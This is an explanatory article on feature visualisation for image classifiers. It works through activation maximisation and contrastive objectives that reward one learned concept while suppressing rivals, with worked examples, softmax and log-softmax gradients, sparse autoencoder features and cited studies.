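# Synthesising inputs that activate one learned concept and suppress the others

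## Learned concepts and the two ways of showing them

Feature visualisation is a set of methods for finding out what the internal parts of a trained neural network respond to. One method builds an input by starting from a random image and changing it step by step until a chosen part of the network responds strongly. A stricter version also requires other parts to respond weakly, so that the image shows what is particular to the chosen part.

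*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) starts from a precedent for this idea in neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly when a bar of light appeared at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such an image the cell's preferred stimulus. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another, but with an artificial network, a computer can calculate how each pixel affects the response and change the image accordingly.

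### Units, activations and concepts

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. CaffeNet, the running example of Nguyen and colleagues, is a version of the AlexNet network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The input is a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The last layer gives the 1,000 scores.

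A unit is any quantity the network computes between its input and its output. It can be a single neuron, a channel (one neuron's calculation repeated at every position in the picture) or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). A unit's activation is its value for a particular picture.

Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels, which people supply only for the last layer. The output unit for "bell pepper" has a name because somebody put bell peppers on the list of categories, but nobody writes such a list for the earlier layers. Researchers looked at the pictures that activated one unit inside CaffeNet and learned that it responds strongly to faces. Nguyen and colleagues note that it responds to the faces of lions as well as those of people, so someone who had tried only portraits would have given it too narrow a name.

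A unit's concept is what people take it to represent. In image classifiers, concepts tend to become more elaborate from layer to layer. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published synthetic images for every channel of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), another ImageNet classifier. Their opening figure, which Koop (2021) reproduces in lecture slides, runs from edges in an early layer through textures, patterns and parts of things to whole objects. The network learned these concepts in training, and each unit is known only by a number until someone looks at the inputs that activate it.

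### A network whose explanations depend on its concepts

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduces the self-explaining neural network, which gives an explanation with every prediction. Its inner units therefore need names, unlike those of a classifier used only for its answers.

They began with linear regression, which multiplies each input quantity by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. People can read such a model because each input has a known meaning, each coefficient gives the size and sign of that input's contribution, and the contributions simply add. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola kept the sum and changed what goes into it. A neural network now produces the coefficients, so they can differ from one input to the next, though a penalty during training keeps them nearly constant among similar inputs. Concepts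 take the place of raw pixels, since people do not recognise a picture pixel by pixel. The prediction becomes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present in it, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the relevance of that concept to the prediction. The explanation is the list of $k$ pairs, each with a concept value and a relevance. The number $k$ has to be small, or nobody could take the list in.

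When no expert has supplied the concepts, the network learns them along with everything else, by minimising

$$L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{stability}} + \xi\, L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises relevances that change too fast as the concepts change. The third penalises the difference between the input and a decoder's reconstruction of it from the concept values alone. The constants $\lambda$ and $\xi$ weight the second and third terms.

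Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose three criteria for a set of learned concepts. The set should preserve the relevant information in the input (fidelity), it should describe each input with a few concepts that do not overlap (diversity), and each concept should have a meaning people immediately understand (grounding). The decoder promotes fidelity, and a sparsity constraint promotes diversity. No term in the formula promotes grounding, which they call more subjective.

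Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiment with handwritten digits shows why an explanation needs grounding. They allowed the network only a handful of concepts. For two of the digits, Concept 3 counted strongly in favour of the prediction, but that means little to a reader who doesn't know what the concept represents. They therefore printed, beside the relevances, a grid of the digits that activated each concept most. The grid for Concept 3 held mainly 7s, and they judged that the concept had to do with diagonal strokes. Concept 4, whose grid held mostly stylised 2s, mattered for the second digit and counted against the prediction for the first.

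They proposed two main ways of grounding a concept:

- pick from a dataset the few real examples for which the concept's value is highest;
- construct, by optimisation, a synthetic input that activates the concept as strongly as possible and does not activate the others.

They added that one could also look directly at the learned weights where the network's structure allows it. They used only the real examples in their experiments and left the other options to future work. Even for real examples, the evidence that grids make concepts understandable is their own reading of the grids; they did not ask outside readers to say what a concept was. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they found concepts with conspicuous colours and patterns, such as stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, they took the relevances to suggest that a blue background had counted against "deer".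 Their measurements tested whether the relevances matched the effect of removing a concept and whether they stayed stable when the input changed slightly.

### Activation maximisation

The technique for synthesising inputs already existed. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named it activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They had also considered picking real examples, but thought it was unclear how many to keep for a unit or how to combine them, and often only part of an example is responsible for the high activation. In a case from Nguyen and colleagues, if a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, we can't tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch was the cause.

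Erhan and colleagues dropped the restriction to existing images and searched among all images of a given size:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit. The norm $\|x\|$ measures the overall magnitude of the pixel values, and $\rho$ is the fixed value it must have. The search is gradient ascent on the input:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
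2. Run the network and compute the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose.
3. Move the whole image a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly increases.

Without the rescaling, one round of this is the update rule

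$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

with $x_t$ the image after $t$ steps and $\epsilon$ the step size. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but training changes the weights and leaves the images alone. In activation maximisation the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

The simplest case is a unit in the first layer. Before any non-linear function, its activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, $a(x) = w \cdot x + b$, so the gradient is the weight pattern $w$ for every image. Each step adds more of $w$, so the random starting image fades and the result is a picture of the weights. Without a limit on the image's norm, the activation could grow forever as the same picture became more intense. In deeper layers, the gradient depends on the current image, and the search may end on different peaks from different starting points.

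Erhan and colleagues tested two kinds of network on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 × 12 pixels. They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most runs arrived at roughly the same pattern. In the third layer, the patterns looked like pseudo-digits for the digit images, and like corners and other compound shapes for the natural patches.

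They also ran an early check on selectivity, meaning how far an input activates its target more than other units. They fed each finished pattern back into the network and recorded the activations of the other units as well as the target. After they corrected for units that respond to very many patterns, each pattern was mostly specific to the unit it came from. The objective did not require this, since $a(x)$ contains only the target.

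With slightly larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single best image, and Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were simple. Modern classifiers present a worse problem. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit from a random start with no further constraint, they got fine-grained noise that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would recognise as one.

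### Units that respond to several things

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, so no single concept fits it. The standard example is a neuron in GoogLeNet that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) made well known. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, synthetic images for this neuron show cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads them over shared ones. When a neuron is polysemantic, one image may show only one of the things it responds to, and a grid of real examples may look like a jumble.

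Sparse autoencoders are the most common remedy. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first. In the form that *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives for image networks, it takes the activations $v$ of one layer and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(v - b_d)), \qquad \hat{v} = W_d z - b_h$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_d$ and $b_h$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $z$ is much longer than $v$, and researchers call its entries features. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{v}$ towards $v$ while keeping most features at zero, so a few active features have to account for each input. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. For ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the sparse autoencoder in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)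 has 16,384 features, of which 16 can be active at a time. The technique began with language models, and *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extends it to image encoders, image generators and language models that accept pictures. The features of a sparse autoencoder have no names either. A common procedure, which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) sets out before proposing an alternative, is to collect the images that activate a feature most and have a language model that can read images write a description.

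Since October 2026, researchers have been arguing in public over how much of this machinery is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its standard examples, including those Cammarata had helped to publish. One is the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata says detects a V-shaped contour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In a version of GoogLeNet with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where earlier work had found almost none. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several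 of its examples still look polysemantic.

Measurements on language models support part of Cammarata's case. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in one model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron may fire on unrelated inputs, but that it contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons therefore remain reasonable units to visualise, alongside the features of sparse autoencoders. The dispute over the V shape is also a reason to interpret the images cautiously, because experts looked at that neuron's images for years and took them to show two unrelated things.

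### What the synthetic route leaves open

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted an input that activates one concept and not the others, which plain activation maximisation does not guarantee. An image that maximises CaffeNet's unit for the hartebeest, an African antelope, is likely to also activate the unit for the impala strongly, because the two animals look alike. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the target unit may not even be the most active one in its layer.

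A score that penalises competing concepts requires a list of them. With a handful of concepts, the list can include all the others, but with 16,384 features it is less clear which ones an image should suppress, or whether suppressing a close relative removes something that belongs to the target. The bell pepper made of noise also raises the questions of how much one must restrict the search to get a recognisable image, and how much of that image then comes from the restriction. If the image does look like something, can people who did not build the network tell from it what the unit responds to?

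## Objectives that reward the target and penalise its rivals

Horns and a brown coat raise both the "hartebeest" and "impala" scores in CaffeNet, so an image made to activate the "hartebeest" unit may activate the "impala" unit even more. Such an image shows an antelope without the features that lead the network to classify it as a hartebeest rather than an impala.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, met this problem when they made images for CaffeNet's output units. The images for many pairs of classes looked alike, such as hartebeest and impala, or baboon and macaque. To check whether their method was at fault, they compared the synthetic images for four pairs of similar classes with the four training photographs that activated each unit most. The photographs looked alike too. For some pairs, they found the same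 small differences in both kinds of picture: the impala has longer horns and yellower skin than the hartebeest, and the bullfrog often has darker, rougher skin than the tree frog. For the Indian and African elephants, they found almost no differences in either kind. The synthetic images represented the classes accurately, but this does not explain how the network tells similar classes apart.

A contrastive objective is a score that rises with the target's activation and falls with its rivals' activations. There are several ways to write one, and they can produce very different images.

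### A case small enough to solve by hand

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and its length may be at most 1. There are two concepts:

$$h_1(x) = x_1, \qquad h_2(x) = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2$$

If the target $h_1$ stood for hartebeest and the rival $h_2$ for impala, $x_1$ could be how much the input looks like an antelope in general, and $x_2$ how strongly it shows some marking that only impalas have. A negative $x_2$ would be the opposite of that marking, such as a pale patch where the impala has a dark one.

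Maximising $h_1$ alone gives $x = (1, 0)$, with $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0.8$. This input is selective in the weak sense that the target is more active than its rival, but not in the stricter sense that the rival is barely active.

### Subtracting the rivals

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote their proposal for a synthetic prototype as a difference:

$$\arg\max_x \; h_i(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x)$$

The gradient is $\nabla h_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla h_j$, where $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to every number in the input. It therefore pushes the target up and every rival down, with the same weights at every step.

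In the example, the objective is $h_1 - h_2 = 0.2\,x_1 - 0.6\,x_2$. This weighted sum is largest when the input points in the direction of its coefficients, so the solution is $x = (0.316, -0.949)$. The target's activation has fallen by more than two thirds to 0.316, and the rival's is −0.316. The $x_2$ component, which has no effect on the target, now accounts for 90% of the input's squared length. A person looking at the "hartebeest" image would see mainly the opposite of an impala's marking.

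This happens because subtracting a negative number adds to the score. Lowering the rival from 0 to −0.316 increases the score as much as raising the target by 0.316, and the score keeps increasing as the rival falls further. Only the limit on the length of $x$ keeps the score finite here.

The penalty also grows with the number of rivals. Adding a second rival identical to the first changes the objective to $h_1 - 2h_2$. Its solution is $x = (-0.447, -0.894)$, where both rivals are at −0.894 and the target is at −0.447, so the input meant to illustrate the target suppresses it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not try the objective. The growing penalty might do little harm with the handful of concepts in their digit experiment, but a layer with 1,000 units would have 999 penalties and only one reward.

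A weight on the penalty is the obvious repair:

$$h_i(x) - \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x), \qquad \text{with gradient} \quad \nabla h_i - \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla h_j$$

For the two concepts, one can work out the result for any $\lambda$:

$$h_1 = \frac{1 - 0.8\lambda}{\sqrt{1 - 1.6\lambda + \lambda^2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{0.8 - \lambda}{\sqrt{1 - 1.6\lambda + \lambda^2}}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the target's activation is 0.894 and the rival's is 0.447. This is a good trade-off, since the target's activation falls by about a tenth and the rival's by almost half. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the target's activation falls to 0.6 and the rival's reaches exactly 0. At larger weights the rival's activation is negative, and from $\lambda = 1.25$ the target's is zero or negative.

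The turning point of 0.8 is the overlap between the two concepts. In a real network, the overlap differs between rivals and changes with the image, so nobody can calculate the right weight in advance. Dividing $\lambda$ by the number of rivals stops the total penalty from growing as rivals are added, but then a single strong rival among 999 has little effect on the objective.

Units also differ in how easily an image can change their activations. In their 2016 experiments with synthetic images, Nguyen and colleagues tried to activate two units at once by maximising the sum of their activations, and found that one often dominated the search. If "bell pepper" is easier to activate than "candle", the image contains a pepper and no candles. They got mixed images only after adding a penalty on the gap between the two activations. Maximising the target's activation minus the rival's can cause the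 same imbalance. If the rival is easier to lower than the target is to raise, the search will mostly lower the rival.

### Stopping the penalty at zero

The reward for negative activations disappears if the penalty applies only to rivals that are active:

$$h_i(x) - \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \max(0, h_j(x))$$

The gradient still has the form $\nabla h_i - \lambda \sum \nabla h_j$, but the sum now includes only rivals with $h_j > 0$. Once a rival reaches zero, it drops out of the sum, and pushing it lower does not improve the objective.

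With $\lambda = 1$, the example gives $h_1 = 0.6$ and $h_2 = 0$. The two versions agree up to $\lambda = 0.8$ and then separate:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Penalty on any value of $h_2$ | Penalty on positive $h_2$ only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0.8$ | $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0.8$ |
| 0.5 | $h_1 = 0.894$, $h_2 = 0.447$ | $h_1 = 0.894$, $h_2 = 0.447$ |
| 0.8 | $h_1 = 0.6$, $h_2 = 0$ | $h_1 = 0.6$, $h_2 = 0$ |
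| 1 | $h_1 = 0.316$, $h_2 = -0.316$ | $h_1 = 0.6$, $h_2 = 0$ |
| 1.25 | $h_1 = 0$, $h_2 = -0.6$ | $h_1 = 0.6$, $h_2 = 0$ |
| 2 | $h_1 = -0.447$, $h_2 = -0.894$ | $h_1 = 0.6$, $h_2 = 0$ |

The choice of weight now matters much less, because any value from 0.8 upwards gives the same input. Silencing a rival that overlaps with the target by 0.8 still lowers the target's activation by 40%, and with an overlap of 0.95 it would lower it by 69%. Whether to silence a rival this similar depends on what the two concepts share, which is a matter for the choice of rivals.

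This version suits units for which zero means "absent". Sparse autoencoder features are an example. ReLU outputs are never negative, so for these features the positive-only penalty is the same as the plain difference. For a classifier's final scores, zero is an arbitrary place to start the penalty, because adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The penalty also still adds up over many rivals, and it pushes equally hard against a rival at 0.01 and one at 10.

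### The target's share of the total

Richert, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Fundamental principles of cortical computation*, measured selectivity with a ratio:

$$s_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and the sum covers all the units, including the target. Their network imitates part of the primate visual system and learned without labels from three nature documentaries. They picked five units at random from its highest level. For each unit, they used the ratio to find the nine video frames in which its share was largest and to synthesise an image that made its share as large as possible.

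Richert and colleagues described each image by 1,000 numbers, one for each of the main patterns of variation in the video frames. They searched through these with the Nelder–Mead method, which doesn't use a gradient but compares the score at a set of trial points and keeps replacing the worst. One unit preferred white, another green vertical structures, and another fine detail in red and green. Several other units also preferred white, but with different textures, so penalising rivals had some use here. These descriptions are the researchers' own interpretations of the images. They did not compare the images with ones made by plain maximisation, which would have shown what the ratio added.

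For a search that does use gradients, the quotient rule gives

$$\nabla s_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j a_j}\Big[(1 - s_i)\,\nabla a_i - s_i \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla a_j\Big]$$

When the target's share is small, the step mostly raises the target. As the share grows, the step shifts towards suppressing the rivals, and it pushes equally hard on each one, however active it is.

The ratio does not depend on the overall level of activation. Activations of (5, 4, 0) and (0.5, 0.4, 0) both give the first unit a share of 5/9. If all the rivals have zero activation, the share is 1 however weakly the target responds, so a very faint image can get a perfect score.

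Negative activations cause a worse failure. In the two-concept example, the activations $h_1 = 0.316$ and $h_2 = -0.316$ sum to zero, so the ratio grows without limit as the search approaches the input that produces them. Richert and colleagues could use the ratio because activations in the layer they examined cannot be negative.

### Softmax and log-softmax

Taking exponentials first makes every term positive:

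$$s_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

This is the softmax function, which classifiers use to turn their final scores, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues recommends maximising either the softmax or its logarithm to get selective images, and applies the formula to the units of any layer. Neuroscientists have since used a version that compares whole clusters of neurons.

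The logarithm is easier to analyse. Because the logarithm of a quotient is a difference,

$$\log s_i = a_i - \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$$

The gradient of the first term is $\nabla a_i$. For the second, the chain rule gives the derivative of the sum divided by the sum itself:

$$\nabla \log \sum_j e^{a_j} = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j}\, \nabla a_j}{\sum_k e^{a_k}} = \sum_j s_j\, \nabla a_j$$

The complete gradient is therefore

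$$\nabla \log s_i = \nabla a_i - \sum_j s_j\, \nabla a_j$$

This has the same form as the gradient of the weighted difference, except that each unit has its own weight, equal to its current softmax value.

Take three units with activations (5, 4, 0), the first being the target. The exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The sum in the gradient includes the target, so its own weight comes off its reward, and the step is

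$$0.273\,\nabla a_1 - 0.268\,\nabla a_2 - 0.005\,\nabla a_3$$

The step pushes about 55 times harder against the strong rival than against the idle one. These weights are set automatically and change with the image. If the third unit became active later in the search, its weight would rise at once.

Log-softmax also works better than a plain sum for a long list of rivals, because it limits how far the penalty can exceed the highest activation in the layer. The penalty $\log \sum_j e^{a_j}$ is never less than that activation and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of units, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes and 9.7 for a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features.

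A high score still does not guarantee a strong activation. Lowering activations of (5, 4, 0) by four each, to (1, 0, −4), leaves the score unchanged because every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels. The target's activation, however, has fallen from 5 to 1. The target's coefficient in the gradient also shrinks once it leads. At (10, 4, 0) its softmax value is 0.9975 and the coefficient is only 0.0025, so the objective does little to raise the activation further. Adding a multiple of the raw activation to the objective keeps the coefficient from approaching zero. With or without this term, anyone who publishes such an image should report the target's activation along with its selectivity.

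In a hidden layer, one must also choose the scale of the activations. Training sets this scale in the output layer, because it fits the softmax probabilities to the labels, but it doesn't do so for hidden activations. One can therefore multiply them by a constant before taking exponentials. A large constant concentrates the penalty on the strongest rival, while a small one spreads it evenly. For example, multiplying activations of (5, 4, 0) by 0.1 gives (0.5, 0.4, 0), with weights of 0.398, 0.360 and 0.242, so the idle rival is penalised two thirds as much as the strong one.

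### Raw scores or probabilities

For years, most researchers who synthesised images for output units maximised the logit and left the softmax out. The practice goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, who brought activation maximisation to ImageNet classifiers. They started from an image of zeros and maximised

$$S_c(I) - \mu \|I\|_2^2$$

where $S_c(I)$ is the logit of class $c$ for the image $I$, and $\mu$ weights a penalty on large pixel values. They avoided the probability because it can rise merely through lower scores for the other classes, and they wanted the search to concentrate on the class in question. They did try it, and reported in one sentence that the results were "not visually prominent". They took this as confirmation, but published no images from the trial.

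The two-concept example supports this reasoning. With two units, the softmax depends only on the difference $h_1 - h_2$, so it has the same solution as the unweighted difference. Moving from the plain solution to the softmax solution raises the target's probability from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowers its activation from 1 to 0.316.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, give the same reason for using logits to generate their images for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. They point out that a high probability may only mean that the other exponentials are small. That is correct, but a high logit also doesn't imply a high probability, as the hartebeest example shows. They did not compare the two objectives either.

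Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, offered another explanation for the poor images. The gradient of the softmax itself is

$$\nabla s_i = s_i \Big(\nabla a_i - \sum_j s_j\, \nabla a_j\Big)$$

which is the log-softmax gradient multiplied by $s_i$. On a random image, the target may have a probability of about one in a thousand, and the gradient is then a thousand times smaller. If some rival leads the target by 10, the factor is below 0.00005. The search barely moves just when it has furthest to go, a problem that mathematicians call poor conditioning. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may have spoiled the earlier images, and that including the other classes did no harm. Taking the logarithm removes the factor.

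They also argue that log-softmax is the correct term in principle. Suppose the aim is to produce images $x$ that are typical of a class $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The first term measures how plausible $x$ is as an image, and it is where priors enter. The second is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the class. Training fits the softmax output to that probability, so this term is the log-softmax rather than the raw logit. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) likewise defines activation maximisation using $\log p(y \mid x)$ and a penalty on the size of the input.

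The derivation is sound, but it shows how to generate typical members of a class, which is a different aim from finding what drives a unit hardest. It also depends on a softmax trained to give probabilities. Hidden layers lack that training, so for them log-softmax is a convenient score without the same justification.

The two explanations for the bad images lead to different predictions about log-softmax, whose gradient points in the same direction as that of softmax and differs only in length. If lowering the other classes' scores causes the bad images, log-softmax should produce them too, but if tiny gradients are the cause, log-softmax should fix the problem. Tiny gradients would also fit the remark by Simonyan and colleagues that the images were not prominent, since the penalty on pixel values would then outweigh the class term and leave the image faint.

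Published results are mixed. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that optimising logits produced images of better visual quality. They mention both explanations, but found that optimising log probabilities did not seem any better than optimising the raw probabilities, which is evidence against conditioning being the only cause. They also say that a strong generative prior fixes the problem, whatever its cause, and that the probability can then be a principled objective. Nguyen and colleagues used such a prior when they found that log-softmax worked well, so the two reports are compatible.

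Tan (2024), in *DAM*, compared the objectives using a classifier that sorts three-dimensional shapes, each made of 1,024 points, into 40 categories such as aeroplane and chair. The prior is a diffusion model, which produces a shape by removing noise in many small steps. Tan generated shapes with each objective and recorded how often the classifier assigned them to the intended class. A quality score combines how representative and varied the shapes are with how close they come to real ones.

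| Objective | Shapes assigned to the intended class | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 4.01 |
| Softmax | 99.7% | 4.83 |
| Log-softmax | 61.5% | 5.68 |

Tan prefers log-softmax because the logit produced more stray points and the softmax produced malformed shapes. But more than a third of the log-softmax shapes did not end up in the intended class, which is poor for an objective designed to favour that class. Tan notes that some shapes may fail the classifier's test because the number of denoising steps limits how long the search can run. The plain softmax, however, hardly ever missed its class. Tan's diffusion model receives the class label as an input, so the shapes may already have resembled the target early on, and the softmax gradient is not so small for shapes that do.

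On this evidence, the logit is the safer choice with a weak prior, and log-softmax becomes attractive with a strong one. Simonyan and colleagues were right that the target's probability can rise while its score stays the same or falls. This is a problem if the image is meant to show how the network represents a class. But if the image is meant to explain why the network predicted "hartebeest" rather than "impala", the objective has to take the impala's score into account.

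### One class against another

For that second purpose, a single rival is enough. The objective is the difference between two logits:

$$a_A(x) - a_B(x) = \log \frac{s_A(x)}{s_B(x)}$$

The equality holds because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. With one rival and a weight of 1, the difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds between the two classes.

One can also see what such an image would contain. The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the activations $z$ in the layer before, so

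$$a_A - a_B = (w_A - w_B) \cdot z + b_A - b_B$$

If a hidden unit counts equally for both animals, its two weights cancel and it no longer affects the search. Only units that favour one class over the other remain. For example, a unit that detects horns in general would drop out, but one that detects the length of the horns might stay.

Log-softmax is a mixture of such pairs. Its gradient can be rewritten as

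$$\nabla \log s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,(\nabla a_i - \nabla a_j)$$

so it contrasts the target with every rival in turn, in proportion to the rival's probability. With activations of (5, 4, 0), the contrast with the second unit makes up 98% of the total weight. When two classes are as close as hartebeest and impala, log-softmax may come down to a comparison of those two until another class catches up.

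The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues suggests maximising "impala" while minimising "hartebeest" to study how a network distinguishes the two, but includes no such images. In the 2016 work on synthetic images, Nguyen and colleagues optimised the softmax probability instead of the logit for the Indian and African elephants, which had looked the same in every picture, and got distinct patterns for the two species. They called the result preliminary, did not publish the images, and said that interpreting them would take further work.

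Heat maps show a similar effect. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) colours the pixels of a photograph red where they count as evidence for a class and blue where they count against it. For a photograph of an elephant, the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. Their maps looked very similar for the logits but rather different for the probabilities. Probability maps are harder to interpret because a pixel can lower the probability of a class either by weakening the evidence for that class or by strengthening the evidence for another.

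A more recent method compares classes inside the network. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, began by explaining single classes. They collected the late-layer activations that contributed to a class, split them into four recurring patterns, and illustrated each pattern with crops from real photographs. To test an explanation, they stacked the best crop for each pattern into one image and gave it to the classifier. The test failed for the Alaskan Malamute in a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. The classifier gave the stacked image a probability of 0.26 for Malamute and 0.42 for Siberian Husky, a similar breed. The crops for both breeds showed mostly dogs' faces, and a reader could not tell from them why the network would choose one breed over the other.

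They then trained a linear classifier to separate the activations typical of the two breeds. It computes

$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

where $x$ is now the vector of activations at one position in the layer. Positive values favour the Malamute. They discarded the activations with negative values, multiplied the rest by $z$, and extracted four patterns as before. The new stacked image got a probability of 0.81 for Malamute.

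To check that the direction $w$ separates classes, they shifted the activations of images from one class towards another. They started from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with ten random classes as destinations, and tried ten shift sizes. At the best size, the average probability of the destination class in an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from almost zero to 0.995 in the late layer, but only to 0.375 in an earlier one. Most random pairs are easy to separate, however, so this is weaker evidence that $w$ separates similar classes like the two dogs.

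The contrast also brought out grass, which the separate explanations had missed. Three of the four Malamute patterns showed it, and only one still showed a dog's head. Herdt and Otero Baguer suspected that the network was using the background, so they pasted a patch of grass into 128 training images that it had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.165 to 0.117, and that of "Malamute" rose from 0.080 to 0.100. A black patch in the same place lowered both slightly, to 0.143 and 0.071, so covering part of the picture does not explain the change. The effect of the grass is small, and a crop showing a dog's tail raised "Malamute" further, to 0.155. Still, grass does help this network tell a Malamute from a husky, even though it is not a feature of the breed.

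## Which concepts to suppress

An image made with a contrastive objective depends on the suppressed concepts as well as the target. Grass appeared in the explanation of the Malamute because the suppressed concept was a husky. If it had been a sports car, the same method would probably have shown a dog's head, since any part of a dog distinguishes a Malamute from a sports car. The suppressed set can range from one concept to every other unit in the layer.

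### From a handful of rivals to sixteen thousand

The digit network of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola has only a handful of concepts, and its training discourages overlap between them, so every concept except the one being activated can be suppressed. Some concepts may still overlap. Concept 3 seemed to be about diagonal strokes and Concept 4 about stylised 2s, and a 2 usually has a diagonal stroke.

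Many of an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 categories are similar to one another, and more than a hundred are dog breeds. If the target is "Malamute", suppressing most of the other 999 units doesn't constrain the search, because nothing about a dog activates units such as "trombone". Only the few closely related categories constrain it, and log-softmax concentrates its penalty on those.

The sparse autoencoder for ResNet-18 has 16,384 features, and for any given image about 99.9% of the features other than the target output exactly zero. A small change to the image leaves them at zero, so they have no gradient and the penalty on them has no effect. The target is also almost certainly inactive on a random starting image, which leaves the search with no gradient to follow. The search can instead start from a real image that activates the target, or maximise the target's value before the ReLU.

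The idle features also upset log-softmax, because $e^0 = 1$ and each of them adds 1 to the denominator. Suppose the target's activation is 5, one rival's is 4, and the other 16,382 features are at zero. The denominator is then about 16,585, of which the rival contributes only 54.6. The step becomes

$$0.991\,\nabla a_1 - 0.003\,\nabla a_2$$

which is almost the same as plain activation maximisation. If the sum covers only the active features, both coefficients are 0.269 and the rival counts again. Multiplying all activations by 3 before taking exponentials has a similar effect.

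### All rivals, the nearest few or the active ones

Suppressing every other concept covers competing concepts that nobody thought to list, but it also suppresses units that rely on some of the same evidence as the target. A short list of the nearest concepts avoids some of this, if nearness is measured in a suitable way. A list based on similar weights would pair hartebeest with impala, which look alike but seldom appear in the same photograph, and suppression would then remove the features the two animals share. A list based on joint activity in a dataset would pair horses with saddles, which look nothing alike but appear together, and suppression would produce a horse without a saddle, which is probably what the reader wants.

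Suppressing only the unwanted concepts that the current image activates keeps the list short and relevant to that image. However, the list has to change during the search, because suppressing one concept may activate another, and a concept near the activation threshold can switch on and off from step to step. A more stable procedure is to run plain activation maximisation first, list the unwanted concepts that the finished image activates, and repeat the search with that list fixed. If the new image activates other unwanted concepts, one can add them to the list and repeat the search.

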